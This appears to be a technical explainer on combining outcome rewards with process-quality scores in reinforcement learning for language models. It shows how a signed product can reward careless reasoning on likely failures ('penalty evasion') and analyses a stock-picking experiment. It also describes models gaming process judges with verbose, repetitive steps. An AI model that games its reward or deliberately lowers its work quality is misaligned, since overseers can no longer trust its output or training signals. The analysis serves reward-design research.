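# Multiplying outcome rewards by process-quality scores: how the sign of the outcome changes the incentive

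## Outcome rewards, process scores and the ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training large language models. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. A developer can score what an attempt achieved (the outcome) or how well the model went about it (the process), and many training setups score both. The training algorithm needs a single number per attempt, so the developer has to combine the two scores into a composite reward. Adding the scores gives the model different incentives from multiplying them, especially when a failed attempt has a negative outcome score. Multiplying that score by the process score gives careless work a smaller penalty than careful work, which can teach the model to work badly whenever it is likely to fail.

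### From a reward to an update

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Given a prompt, a policy assigns a probability to every possible response, and it produces an attempt by sampling from those probabilities one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The reward is the number that the attempt earns. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the policy-gradient update, the basic step of this kind of training, to a product of two quantities:

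change in the model's parameters ∝ A × (direction that makes the attempt more likely)

The update multiplies the gradient of the attempt's log-probability by a factor A, which measures how good the attempt was. A positive A makes the attempt more likely, a negative A makes it less likely, and the magnitude of A scales the update.

The raw reward could serve as A, but it works poorly. If every attempt at an easy prompt scores between 0.8 and 1, raw rewards push up the probability of every attempt, including the worst. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, such as an average reward. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt scored than the baseline. Lambert explains that a baseline that does not depend on the attempt reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value.

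Much of the research on reasoning models uses a form of advantage from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network of comparable size to supply the baseline. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and compares them with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

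Every token of attempt i then has the advantage Aᵢ. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a group of four attempts at one mathematics problem, with rewards 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.41, so the advantages are roughly 0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and 0.9. The third attempt earned a positive reward, but the update makes it less likely because that reward is below the group mean. The sign of a reward, whether simple or composite, therefore does not determine the sign of its advantage.

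If all the attempts in a group score the same, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When the reward depends only on correctness, this happens in every all-fail group, meaning a group in which every attempt is wrong.

### Outcome rewards

An outcome reward, r, scores the result of an attempt, regardless of how the model reached it. The cleanest outcome rewards come from a program that checks the result, and training with them is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs unit tests, and the reward can be the fraction that pass. For investment picks, the reward can be their return, which is negative when they lose money. Where no program can check the result, developers use a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices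 between pairs of responses to score new responses. Its scores can also be negative.

Outcome rewards differ in the value they assign to an incorrect answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, while *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 and −1. When correctness is the whole reward, GRPO computes the same advantages from either scheme.

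Outcome rewards are appealing because a trustworthy checker is hard to fool, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes. But they are sparse. If a 200-token solution ends in the wrong answer, a single number at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) add in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* that the rewards become nearly constant when the training problems are much too easy or much too hard for the model, which leaves it little to learn from. They also note that an outcome reward treats sound reasoning with a small slip at the end the same as nonsense.

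The opposite error is to reward lucky answers. Ye and colleagues give the example of a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of which is counterfeit. The model starts by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. Those two sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so the deductions that follow are worthless. The model then answers "2 weighings", which is correct, and receives the full reward. If α is the share of attempts with valid reasoning and ε is the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer, the expected reward is about α + ε(1 − α), where the second term comes from luck. In 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model before reinforcement learning, Anthropic's model Claude judged that 26.28% of the correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. Training on outcomes alone did not make this worse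 in their experiments, and afterwards 8% of correct test answers rested on flawed reasoning.

Some of this luck may be memory. Mang and colleagues had annotators sort a small model's right-but-unsound solutions into six types. In one type, which they call a Miracle Step, the derivation goes nowhere until the correct expression suddenly appears. They then made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer 83% of the time for problems with Miracle Steps, against 63% for the other types. This is a correlation, as they acknowledge, but it is consistent with the model recalling the answer and writing a derivation around it. Larger models had the problem too. On 32 questions chosen because they were hard to answer with sound reasoning, the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning ranged from 4 in 29 for GPT-5-thinking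 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini, both leading models in 2025. The shares would presumably be lower on ordinary questions.

Unit tests can also reward incorrect code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared an ordinary test suite with a hardened one and found that 8.82% of the rewarded attempts were false positives. Of those, 47.57% were wrong programs, or about 4% of all rewarded attempts. The rest came from causes such as defective tests and timeouts.

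### Process scores

A process score, q, measures how well the model carried out the attempt, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It often comes from a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning. Lambert describes the usual training labels as −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a correct one, and notes that a step can be correct without making progress toward the answer. The developer must then combine the step scores into one number, for instance by taking their mean or minimum.

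Process scores can also come from an AI judge with a rubric. Mang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a separate rubric for each problem, then trained a small model to grade solutions against it from 0 to 10. The grades were an informative but imperfect measure of soundness. Among solutions with correct answers, 98.2% of those graded 0 had unsound reasoning, compared with 17.6% of those graded 10.

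A third method compares the attempt with reference material. For example, the R1-VL system, cited in *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), extracts keywords from the reasoning steps and matches them to predefined rules.

Some process scores are products. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies several factors, each of which shrinks as the share of one kind of bad step, such as redundant or erroneous steps, grows. The paper's stated reason for not adding the factors is that length can cancel out quality in a sum. It also keeps every factor above zero so that one bad category cannot reduce the whole score to zero. Because all the factors are positive, better work always gives a higher product.

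Some strong results support process scores. Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with the rubric grade and tested the model on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The share of problems for which it found at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 tries rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged the soundness, which could have favoured the rubric-trained model, but a check against human annotators found no such bias.

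But process scores are much easier to game than a good answer checker, because they mostly come from learned models with blind spots. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a maximisation problem in which the model wrongly assumes that all four variables are equal. The rest of the argument is internally consistent, but the answer, 3/4, is wrong. The attempt still received a process score of 0.736, well above the average of 0.643 for the wrong attempts in the same group. A model can learn to exploit such blind spots during training. When Ye and colleagues added step scores to the outcome reward, the model learned to write verbose, repetitive steps that raised its average step score, and its accuracy over five benchmarks finished at 47.3%, below the 49.9% from outcome rewards alone.

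Process scores sometimes provide no useful signal. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the scores it tried, which included AI judges, rule-based matching of intermediate values and entropy-based heuristics, helped on three model sizes and two datasets. A plausible score for linear algebra looked quite different from one for logical inference, and the search for a general recipe failed.

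### Sum, product and gate

Each kind of score compensates for a weakness in the other, so developers often use both. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists examples from code generation, where unit tests supply the outcome score, and from translating questions into database queries. There are three basic ways to combine the scores into one reward.

The sum is r + wq, where the weight w sets how much quality counts. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses an equivalent form, λq + (1 − λ)r, and tries λ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. These settings correspond to w of about 0.11, 1 and 9, which is a much wider range. Some methods add advantages instead of rewards. Wang and colleagues, for example, compute a separate advantage from the process score and add it to the GRPO advantage.

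The product is rq. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) argues for this form in a closely related setting, where the second score depends on response length. It objects to the sum because a model can make up for a worse answer by doing well on the other term. Multiplication prevents this, since a reward of zero stays at zero whatever the other factor is.

The gate adds the quality term only when the answer is right, so the reward is r + wq if r = 1 and r otherwise. *StructReward* (2026) uses this rule. It rewards matches with reference steps only if the final answer is correct, so partial matches cannot compensate for a wrong answer.

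Four invented attempts at one problem show how the rules differ. Two reach the right answer and two do not. In each pair one attempt is careful, with q = 0.9, and one careless, with q = 0.2. The weight w is 0.5. Here are the composite rewards when a wrong answer counts as 0:

| Attempt | r | q | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, careful | 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| Right, careless | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
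| Wrong, careful | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, careless | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules rank the careful success first, and only the sum gives the failures different scores. The product and the gate rank the attempts identically. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* notes that multiplicative and gated rewards are equivalent in general when the outcome is binary. The product penalizes the careless success more, leaving it only a fifth of its reward.

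Now let a wrong answer count as −1 and change nothing else:

| Attempt | r | q | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, careful | 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| Right, careless | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Wrong, careful | −1 | 0.9 | −0.55 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Wrong, careless | −1 | 0.2 | −0.90 | −0.20 | −1 |

Under the sum, both failures drop by one point and the careful one stays ahead by 0.35. Under the gate, they still tie. Only the ordering in the product column looks wrong. The careless failure scores −0.20 and the careful failure −0.90, because q now multiplies a negative reward, so a larger q lowers the score.

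That ordering is appropriate in some uses of the formula. Ye and colleagues compute almost exactly this signed product, the average step score (less a correction for odd step counts) times an outcome of 1 or −1, but they use it only to select attempts for training, never as the reward. It measures whether process and outcome agree, as they do in a careless failure. One version of their method prefers to keep such failures as negative examples, and the ordinary outcome reward then makes them less likely. Using the product itself as the reward would instead penalize these failures less than careful ones.

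## How a product turns against quality when the outcome is negative

### The derivative

The ordering in the product column follows from one derivative. If the composite reward is R = rq, then

∂R/∂q = r

so raising the process score by 0.1 changes the reward by 0.1 × r. After a success worth 1, the extra care earns 0.1. After a failure worth −1 it costs 0.1, and after a failure worth 0 it makes no difference. Larger losses strengthen the effect. If the outcome reward is the return on a stock pick, careless reasoning saves four times as much on a pick that loses 8% as on one that loses 2%. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, trained a stock-picking model on such a product, among other rewards, and call the resulting behaviour penalty evasion: the model lowers its process score in order to shrink the penalty for a bad outcome.

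*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* uses the same derivative to argue for products. Its second factor is larger for shorter responses, so the incentive to be brief grows with the outcome reward. This holds in the paper's setting, where outcome rewards lie between 0 and 1, but when the reward is negative, the incentive reverses and favours longer responses.

Subtracting a baseline does not remove the reversal. The same paper splits the product, measured against its group average, into three parts. Written for quality instead of length, with bars for group averages, the split is

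rq − average of rq = r(q − q̄) + q̄(r − r̄) − cov(r, q)

where cov(r, q) is the covariance, which measures how far r and q rise and fall together. In the first part, r multiplies the attempt's quality relative to the group. In an all-fail group where every r is −1, the other two parts are zero and only this one remains. Take four failed attempts with process scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Their rewards relative to the average are −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes but not the signs, so the update makes the two more careful attempts less likely and the two more careless ones more likely. On correctness alone, the model would have learned nothing from this group. With the product, it learns to be careless.

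The same multiplication appears in robot control. *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots to respect constraints, multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the robot violates a constraint. The factor 1 − δ resembles a process score because it is high when the robot behaves well. The robot is meant to learn to satisfy the constraints because violations reduce its future reward.

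That works for positive rewards, but designers also use negative ones, for instance to discourage high power consumption. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) shows that the factor also shrinks these penalties exactly when a violation occurs. For example, with invented numbers, a robot running at its power limit receives a penalty of 2. If it exceeds the limit, the raw penalty rises to 3, but δ rises to 0.5, which reduces the penalty to 1.5. For the strictest constraints, δ reaches 1 and the penalty disappears. A violation also scales down the robot's later rewards, which works against this effect as long as those rewards are positive on balance. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues fixed the problem by rewriting each penalty as a reward that is never negative, so the robot receives a smaller reward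 when it uses more power.

### What the policy can foresee

A language model does not know r while it is working, so it cannot wait for a failure and then decide to have been careless. Its training depends on how a way of working pays on average. Suppose for now that quality has no effect on the outcome. The expected reward on a prompt is then

E[R] = q × E[r]

and training pushes quality up or down according to the sign of the expected outcome. If a success scores +a, a failure scores −b and the probability of success is p, the expected outcome is

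E[r] = ap − b(1 − p) = (a + b)p − b

This is negative whenever

p < b/(a + b)

With scores of +1 and −1, the threshold is one half. The four attempts in the earlier table are exactly at this threshold, because careful work earns 0.7 more in each of the two successes and 0.7 less in each of the two failures. A failure score of −0.25 would lower the threshold to 0.2, and one of −3 would raise it to 0.75. If failures score 0, the threshold is 0 and the product never rewards lower quality. The same formula gives the success rate below which a model would do better to decline to answer and receive a reward of 0, because an attempt with a process score of 0 also earns 0.

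The effect of training depends on whether the policy can tell in advance which prompts it is likely to fail. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate, and that success scores +1 and failure −1. If the policy can't tell them apart, its success rate is 60% and its expected outcome is 0.2, so training raises quality everywhere. If it can, the expected outcome is 0.8 on easy prompts and −0.4 on hard ones. Its average reward is then 0.2 if it is careful on every prompt but 0.4 if it is careful only on the easy ones, so training lowers quality on the hard ones. A developer who looks only at average quality, or only at successful attempts, could easily miss this drop.

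Foresight can also reduce carelessness. If the success rates are 70% and 10%, the overall rate is 40% and the expected outcome is −0.2. A policy without foresight then learns to be careless on every prompt, including those it would usually solve, while a policy with foresight stays careful on the easier half.

Before a language model starts writing, its internal activations already contain some information about whether it will succeed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read the activations after the model has read a problem. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most of the results on mathematics and coding were between about 0.7 and 0.9. The highest, 0.91, was for a small coding model,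 although a classifier that saw only the words of the problem reached 0.86 on the same task. Either the activations or the words would let a policy separate likely failures from likely successes, so it hardly matters for penalty evasion which one it relies on.

The signal weakened when the model reasoned for longer. As OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort on mathematics, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0% and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may have remained in a form that a linear probe detects poorly. These results don't prove that a policy would use the information, but a model computes its responses from these activations, so training could plausibly teach it to.

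On long coding tasks, models are much worse at predicting whether they will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. Before any attempt, each model estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. It could read the task and the code but not run anything. AUROC was 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, even the two better results are barely distinguishable from guessing. Asking again during the attempt did not reliably help. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of its attempts, but by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

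On tasks this hard, however, a signed product would push quality down even if the model couldn't foresee whether it would fail. The three models succeeded 22%, 35% and 27% of the time, so with scores of +1 and −1 their expected outcomes would be −0.56, −0.30 and −0.46. These are all far enough below zero for the product to favor lower quality across the whole set. Newer models would succeed more often, but a model learns little from tasks it nearly always solves, so failures are likely to stay common in training.

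The models in that experiment were also overconfident, and Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also reports overconfidence in every model tested, although most of them predicted their own successes better than chance. *Blind Spots* (2026) found overconfidence on tasks in a computer terminal, where the gap between predicted and actual success rates ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 on the easier of two benchmarks to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the harder one.

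An overconfident model can still learn to evade penalties by being careless on a type of problem that it predicts it will solve. Overconfidence could prevent this if the model chose its effort by calculating the expected reward, since a model that expects to succeed has no reason to be careless. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that models' decisions were approximately rational given their own inflated estimates of success. But reinforcement learning does not use those estimates, and instead makes whatever scored well in the sampled attempts more common.

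### When careful work also raises the chance of success

So far, quality has had no effect on the outcome. Usually careful work succeeds more often, so a model that gives up on quality also gives up successes. Writing p(q) for the success rate at quality q, the expected reward is

E[R] = q[(a + b)p(q) − b]

and its slope, the change in expected reward per unit of quality, is

[(a + b)p(q) − b] + q(a + b)p′(q)

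where p′(q) is the rate at which success rises with quality. The part in brackets is the incentive from before, which is negative when the success rate is below the threshold. The other part is the value of the extra successes. It contains a factor of q, which makes it weakest for a careless policy, because a success with a low process score earns very little.

If a = b = 1 and p(q) = 0.2 + 0.2q, full quality doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, and the expected reward under the signed product is 0.4q² − 0.6q. The table compares this with the outcome reward alone and with a product in which failures score 0.

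| Quality q | Success rate | Outcome alone (+1 or −1) | Product, failure = −1 | Product, failure = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 25% | −0.50 | −0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 30% | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 35% | −0.30 | −0.225 | 0.2625 |
| 1 | 40% | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

The outcome reward alone favours careful work, because careful work succeeds more often. Multiplying it by the process score, which the developer presumably added to encourage care, reverses that incentive. Under the signed product, the best policy has zero quality. It earns 0, whereas a careful policy would earn −0.2 but solve twice as many problems. If failures scored 0 rather than a negative number, the same product would favour full quality.

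Training may not reach the best policy, however. The slope of the signed product is 0.8q − 0.6, which is negative below q = 0.75 and positive above it. If q changes in small steps, a policy that starts at 0.7 falls to 0, while one that starts at 0.8 rises to 1. Two training runs with the same reward and slightly different starting models could therefore end at opposite extremes.

This assumes that each policy samples only attempts close to its current quality, but real policies vary more. Any attempt with a quality below 0.5 gets more reward on average than a fully careful one, so if a careful policy occasionally produces such attempts, the updates make them more common. Starting from a careful policy therefore gives less protection than the slope suggests, especially when the developer encourages varied attempts to help exploration.

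The result does not depend on these particular numbers. With a process score of 0, the expected reward is 0 whatever the success rate. If even fully careful work succeeds less often than b/(a + b), every positive process score gives a negative expected reward, so the best policy is to score 0. This is true however much quality raises the success rate, as long as the rate stays below the threshold. With outcome scores of +1 and −1, the threshold is 50%, so if quality raised the success rate from 1% to 49%, the signed product would still give a higher expected reward to the policy that succeeds 1% of the time.

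If careful work clears the threshold, full quality is best, but training can still push a weak starting model toward zero quality. With p(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q, the expected reward is q² − 0.6q. A fully careful policy succeeds 70% of the time and earns 0.4 on average, but the slope of the expected reward is negative below q = 0.3. A model that starts below that point and changes in small steps learns to be careless on problems it could have learned to solve most of the time.

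### What the effect requires

Penalty evasion can only occur if some outcomes are negative, as they can be with financial returns, correctness scores of +1 and −1, and the raw scores of many reward models.

Failures must also be common enough to bring the success rate below the threshold. If the policy can recognise a type of prompt on which the model usually fails, that type alone is enough, even when the success rate across the whole training set is above the threshold.

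Finally, the policy must be able to lower its process score with little loss. Any model can reason badly, so the only drawback is lost successes, and these can be few. When Sun and colleagues trained their model on investment returns alone, the score for how well its reasoning matched the evidence and its decisions fell from 0.897 to 0.437, yet its return on the Chinese test market rose from 32.6% to 37.6%. In mathematics, careless reasoning would normally lose more correct answers. But on problems far beyond its ability, the model will fail however carefully it works, so it has no successes to lose. The signed product also rewards carelessness most on these problems.

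Penalty evasion differs from the more familiar problem of fooling the judge. A model that fools the judge raises its process score without working any better, as in the earlier example of verbose, repetitive steps. In penalty evasion, the score falls because the work is worse. A more accurate judge helps against fooling but not against penalty evasion, since even a perfectly accurate process score would give a careless failure a smaller penalty than a careful one. Sun and colleagues also treat the two problems separately. They offer a different reward formula against penalty evasion, and leave open whether their model would learn to fool the judge with longer training.

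Under a signed product, a higher process score from the judge increases the penalty for a wrong answer. The flawed solution to the maximisation problem described earlier had a higher process score than the average wrong attempt in its group, so with an outcome of −1 it would also have received a larger penalty. A model could learn to pad its work on problems it expects to solve and neglect it on the rest.

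Reversing the factor for failures can replace one problem with another. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to decide whether requests to an AI system violate a company's policies. It multiplies a signed score for each decision by a factor based on a judge's rating of the reasoning, and it reverses the factor for wrong decisions so that poor reasoning increases the penalty. On its own, this reversal would also have let good reasoning reduce the penalty, and the model could have learned to argue persuasively for wrong decisions. *AdaGuard* therefore sets a minimum of 1 on the reversed factor, so that good reasoning can't reduce the penalty below its original size.

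## Penalty evasion in a stock-picking model

The clearest direct measurement of penalty evasion comes from a stock-picking experiment by Sun and colleagues. They compare a signed product with three other rewards on the same task, and report the process score separately for attempts that made money and attempts that lost it.

### The task

Each prompt covers one trading day and contains about 30,000 tokens of news, market data and commentary. It also assigns the model one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for sustainable dividends. The model reasons about this material and names up to five stocks to buy or sell. The outcome reward r is the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus the return of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. Sun and colleagues also subtract 0.3 percentage points for trading costs, so a portfolio that only matches the index counts as a small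 loss.

One attempt printed in the paper illustrates the reason for scoring the process as well as the outcome. The assigned style is to find distressed companies with new management, but the day's news has nothing about new management or debt. The model writes this repeatedly. It then lists companies with good earnings, misreads one company's 570% rise in earnings as beating forecasts by 570%, and writes that good results might be a sign of a turnaround. If the five stocks it buys happen to rise, a reward based only on the outcome gives the attempt full credit despite this reasoning.

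To compute the process score, a retrieval step first picks out the passages about the chosen stocks, which cuts the text to about 10,000 tokens. An AI judge, Doubao-seed-1.8, then gives three scores from 0 to 1:

- factuality, for whether the evidence supports the reasoning
- deduction, for whether the decision follows from the reasoning
- consistency, for whether the decision fits the evidence

Their mean is the process score q, which the paper writes as s.

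Sun and colleagues used GRPO, with eight attempts per prompt, to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on Chinese market news from July 2024 to June 2025. The tests covered July to October 2025 in both China and the United States, a market absent from the training data. They repeated the training with five random seeds and report averages.

### Four rewards

The first reward is the return alone, r. The second is the sum r + 2q, and the third is the plain signed product rq. The fourth is an asymmetric rule that uses a different multiplier for gains and losses:

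R = r(0.5 + q) if r > 0

R = r(2 − q) if r ≤ 0

After a gain, better reasoning raises the multiplier from 0.5 towards 1.5. After a loss, it lowers the multiplier from 2 towards 1, which reduces the penalty but never below the loss itself.

Here is what the four rewards pay for invented picks that gain or lose 4%, with r in percentage points:

| Attempt | Return only | Sum | Product | Asymmetric |
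|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, q = 0.9 | 4 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Gain, q = 0.2 | 4 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Loss, q = 0.9 | −4 | −2.2 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Loss, q = 0.2 | −4 | −3.6 | −0.8 | −7.2 |

Careful reasoning raises the reward by 1.4 under the sum, whether the stock rises or falls. Under the product, it raises the reward by 2.8 after the gain but lowers it by 2.8 after the loss. Under the asymmetric rule, it raises the reward by 2.8 in both cases.

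The unit of r matters only for the sum. If a 4% gain counted as 0.04, the quality term would be much larger than the return. In the other three rewards, a change of unit has no effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The only reason the paper gives for the weight of 2 is to balance the magnitudes.

### Results in the two markets

The main results cover three of the four rewards. The fourth, the plain product, appears only in a smaller comparison. The hallucination rate is a separate measure of ungrounded content, which the paper does not define further.

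| Model | China: return | China: q | China: hallucination | US: return | US: q | US: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.60% | 0.897 | 0.019 | 16.90% | 0.774 | 0.069 |
| Return only | 37.62% | 0.437 | 0.225 | 12.63% | 0.659 | 0.141 |
| Sum | 39.38% | 0.956 | 0.004 | 11.40% | 0.758 | 0.092 |
| Asymmetric | 37.76% | 0.974 | 0.001 | 15.34% | 0.777 | 0.080 |

In China, training on returns alone ruined the model's reasoning, and both rewards that included a process score prevented this without reducing returns. The asymmetric rule produced the highest process score, but the summed reward scored nearly as high and earned slightly higher returns.

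In the American market, however, the untrained model earned more than any of the trained ones. The asymmetric rule did best among the three trained models, but its process score was practically the same as the untrained model's and its hallucination rate was slightly higher. Its returns had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, so its lead of about four points over the sum rule could easily be chance. Sun and colleagues describe this as superior generalisation across markets, which is fair only in comparison with the other trained models.

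High process scores in this experiment are not reliable evidence of good investment reasoning in general. The judge that scored the test attempts also supplied the training reward, so training could have taught a model to produce whatever that judge scores highly. The judge's scoring also seems peculiar. For China, it gave the untrained 8-billion-parameter model 0.897 but Anthropic's much larger Claude 4 Sonnet only 0.543.

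The results also depended heavily on what the judge read. When it read the whole prompt instead of the retrieved passages, the return in China under the asymmetric rule dropped from 37.76% to 26.45%, and the average process score fell from 0.974 to 0.807.

### The plain product

The smaller comparison trains one model on the plain product and another on the asymmetric rule, then splits their attempts by whether the picks made money:

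| Reward | q, profit | q, loss | Hallucination, profit | Hallucination, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.711 | 0.578 | 0.104 | 0.176 |
| Asymmetric | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

When the outcome reward was multiplied by the process score, the process score was 0.133 lower on losing attempts than on profitable ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap to penalty evasion, but the gap alone is weaker evidence for that than it seems.

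The model writes its reasoning ten days before anyone knows the return, so it would need some foresight to be careless specifically on losing attempts. Without foresight, the gap must have another cause, and an obvious candidate is that badly reasoned trades lose money more often. If so, the same gap would appear in a model that had never received a process score.

The untrained model, which has no penalty to evade, would have been a good check on this, as would the model trained on returns alone, but the paper does not split either model's scores by profit and loss.

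The asymmetric model provides a partial check, since its reward always favours better reasoning. Its scores also fell on losing attempts, though only by 0.009. Scores this close to the maximum left little room for a larger gap, so it makes sense to compare shortfalls from 1 instead. On losses, the shortfall grew from 0.025 to 0.034 under the asymmetric rule, a factor of about 1.4, and from 0.289 to 0.422 under the product, a factor of about 1.5. By this measure, losing attempts were worse by a similar proportion under both rewards, but scores under the product were much lower to begin with.

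Other research gives some reason to doubt that bad reasoning causes losses. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), language models built portfolios from historical data and held them for a quarter. A judge scored the reasoning on its logic, evidence, treatment of alternatives and causal claims. Over 210 runs, this score had a correlation of 0.03 with the return and 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to volatility. More demanding prompts raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84 without consistently raising returns.

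If the same were true of the stock-picking model, losing trades would be noticeably worse reasoned only if training had made them so. However, Huang and colleagues studied a different model with a different judge, and they averaged the reasoning of several agents over a whole portfolio. Even a modest correlation, perhaps 0.1 to 0.2, could also produce a gap of 0.133 if the scores varied as widely as they did after training on returns alone. The 210 runs are too few to rule out a true correlation at the lower end of that range.

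### How much foresight the model would need

The less the model varies its reasoning quality, the better its forecasts must be to produce the two averages under the product. At the extreme, a policy would reason perfectly (q = 1) whenever it expected a profit and score 0 whenever it expected a loss. To match the averages, it would have to expect a profit on 71.1% of the attempts that turn out profitable and on 57.8% of those that turn out to lose. If profits and losses are equally common, its forecasts would be right about 57% of the time.

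For stocks, 57% is hard to reach. The asset manager Mirova summarizes a study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu that used more than 900 possible predictors of American stock returns. Their best methods explained about 0.33% to 0.40% of the variation in monthly returns outside the training data. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, or to guessing the direction correctly about 52% of the time.

The Chinese market may be somewhat easier to predict. Leippold, Wang and Zhou (2022), in *Machine Learning in the Chinese Stock Market*, found that the large number of retail investors makes returns more predictable over short periods, especially for small companies. According to *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), language models' scores of headlines also predict how prices drift afterwards, even for headlines published after the models' training data end, and again more so for small stocks.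 But these signals are weak. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a one-step improvement in a model's reading of a headline was associated with a next-day return only 0.21% higher, in a period that the model's training data covered.

A model could foresee returns much better if it remembered them. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes research in which models recalled exact returns from before their training cutoff and none from after it. Qwen3-8B came out in April 2025, so it may have remembered returns from some of the earlier training days, but it cannot have remembered any from the test period. It could also have memorized outcomes during reinforcement learning. With about 240 trading days in a year and 15 styles, there are about 3,600 prompts, and a model that sees the same prompts several times could learn which ones tend to end in losses.

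A model that remembers which stocks fell, however, can do better by picking other stocks than by reasoning carelessly. Penalty evasion helps only if the model expects to lose whatever it picks, which could happen if its assigned style restricts its choice. For example, if dividend stocks trailed the index for most of the training year, the model could learn that the dividend style usually loses and reason less carefully when assigned it. It would not need to remember any particular day, and the habit would carry over to the test period. If dividend stocks kept trailing the index, a gap in process scores between profits and losses would appear there too. A breakdown of the scores by style would show this pattern, but the paper doesn't include one.

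The paper does not specify which attempts the comparison covers, which matters because memory could help on training days but not on test days. The asymmetric model averages 0.975 on profitable attempts and 0.966 on losses. Its overall score in the Chinese test, 0.974, lies between them, which suggests that the averages come from that test. But 0.974 is so close to the higher average that at least 87% of the attempts would have to be profitable, which seems high for stock picking. Either the averages for losses are based on rather few attempts, or the comparison uses other data.

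### Stronger evidence from the profitable attempts

The profitable attempts are better evidence about the product than the gap is. When r is positive, raising q by 0.1 adds 0.1 × r under both the product and the asymmetric rule. The asymmetric rule also adds 0.5r regardless of quality, so if anything the product puts relatively more weight on reasoning after a gain. Yet on profitable attempts the product-trained model scored 0.711, while the model trained with the asymmetric rule scored 0.975.

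If the two training runs differed only in their reward, this difference must come from the losses, because the rules treat quality differently only on losses. This could happen without the model foreseeing which attempts will lose. If it can't tell losing attempts from profitable ones, the losses weaken its incentive to reason carefully on all of them.

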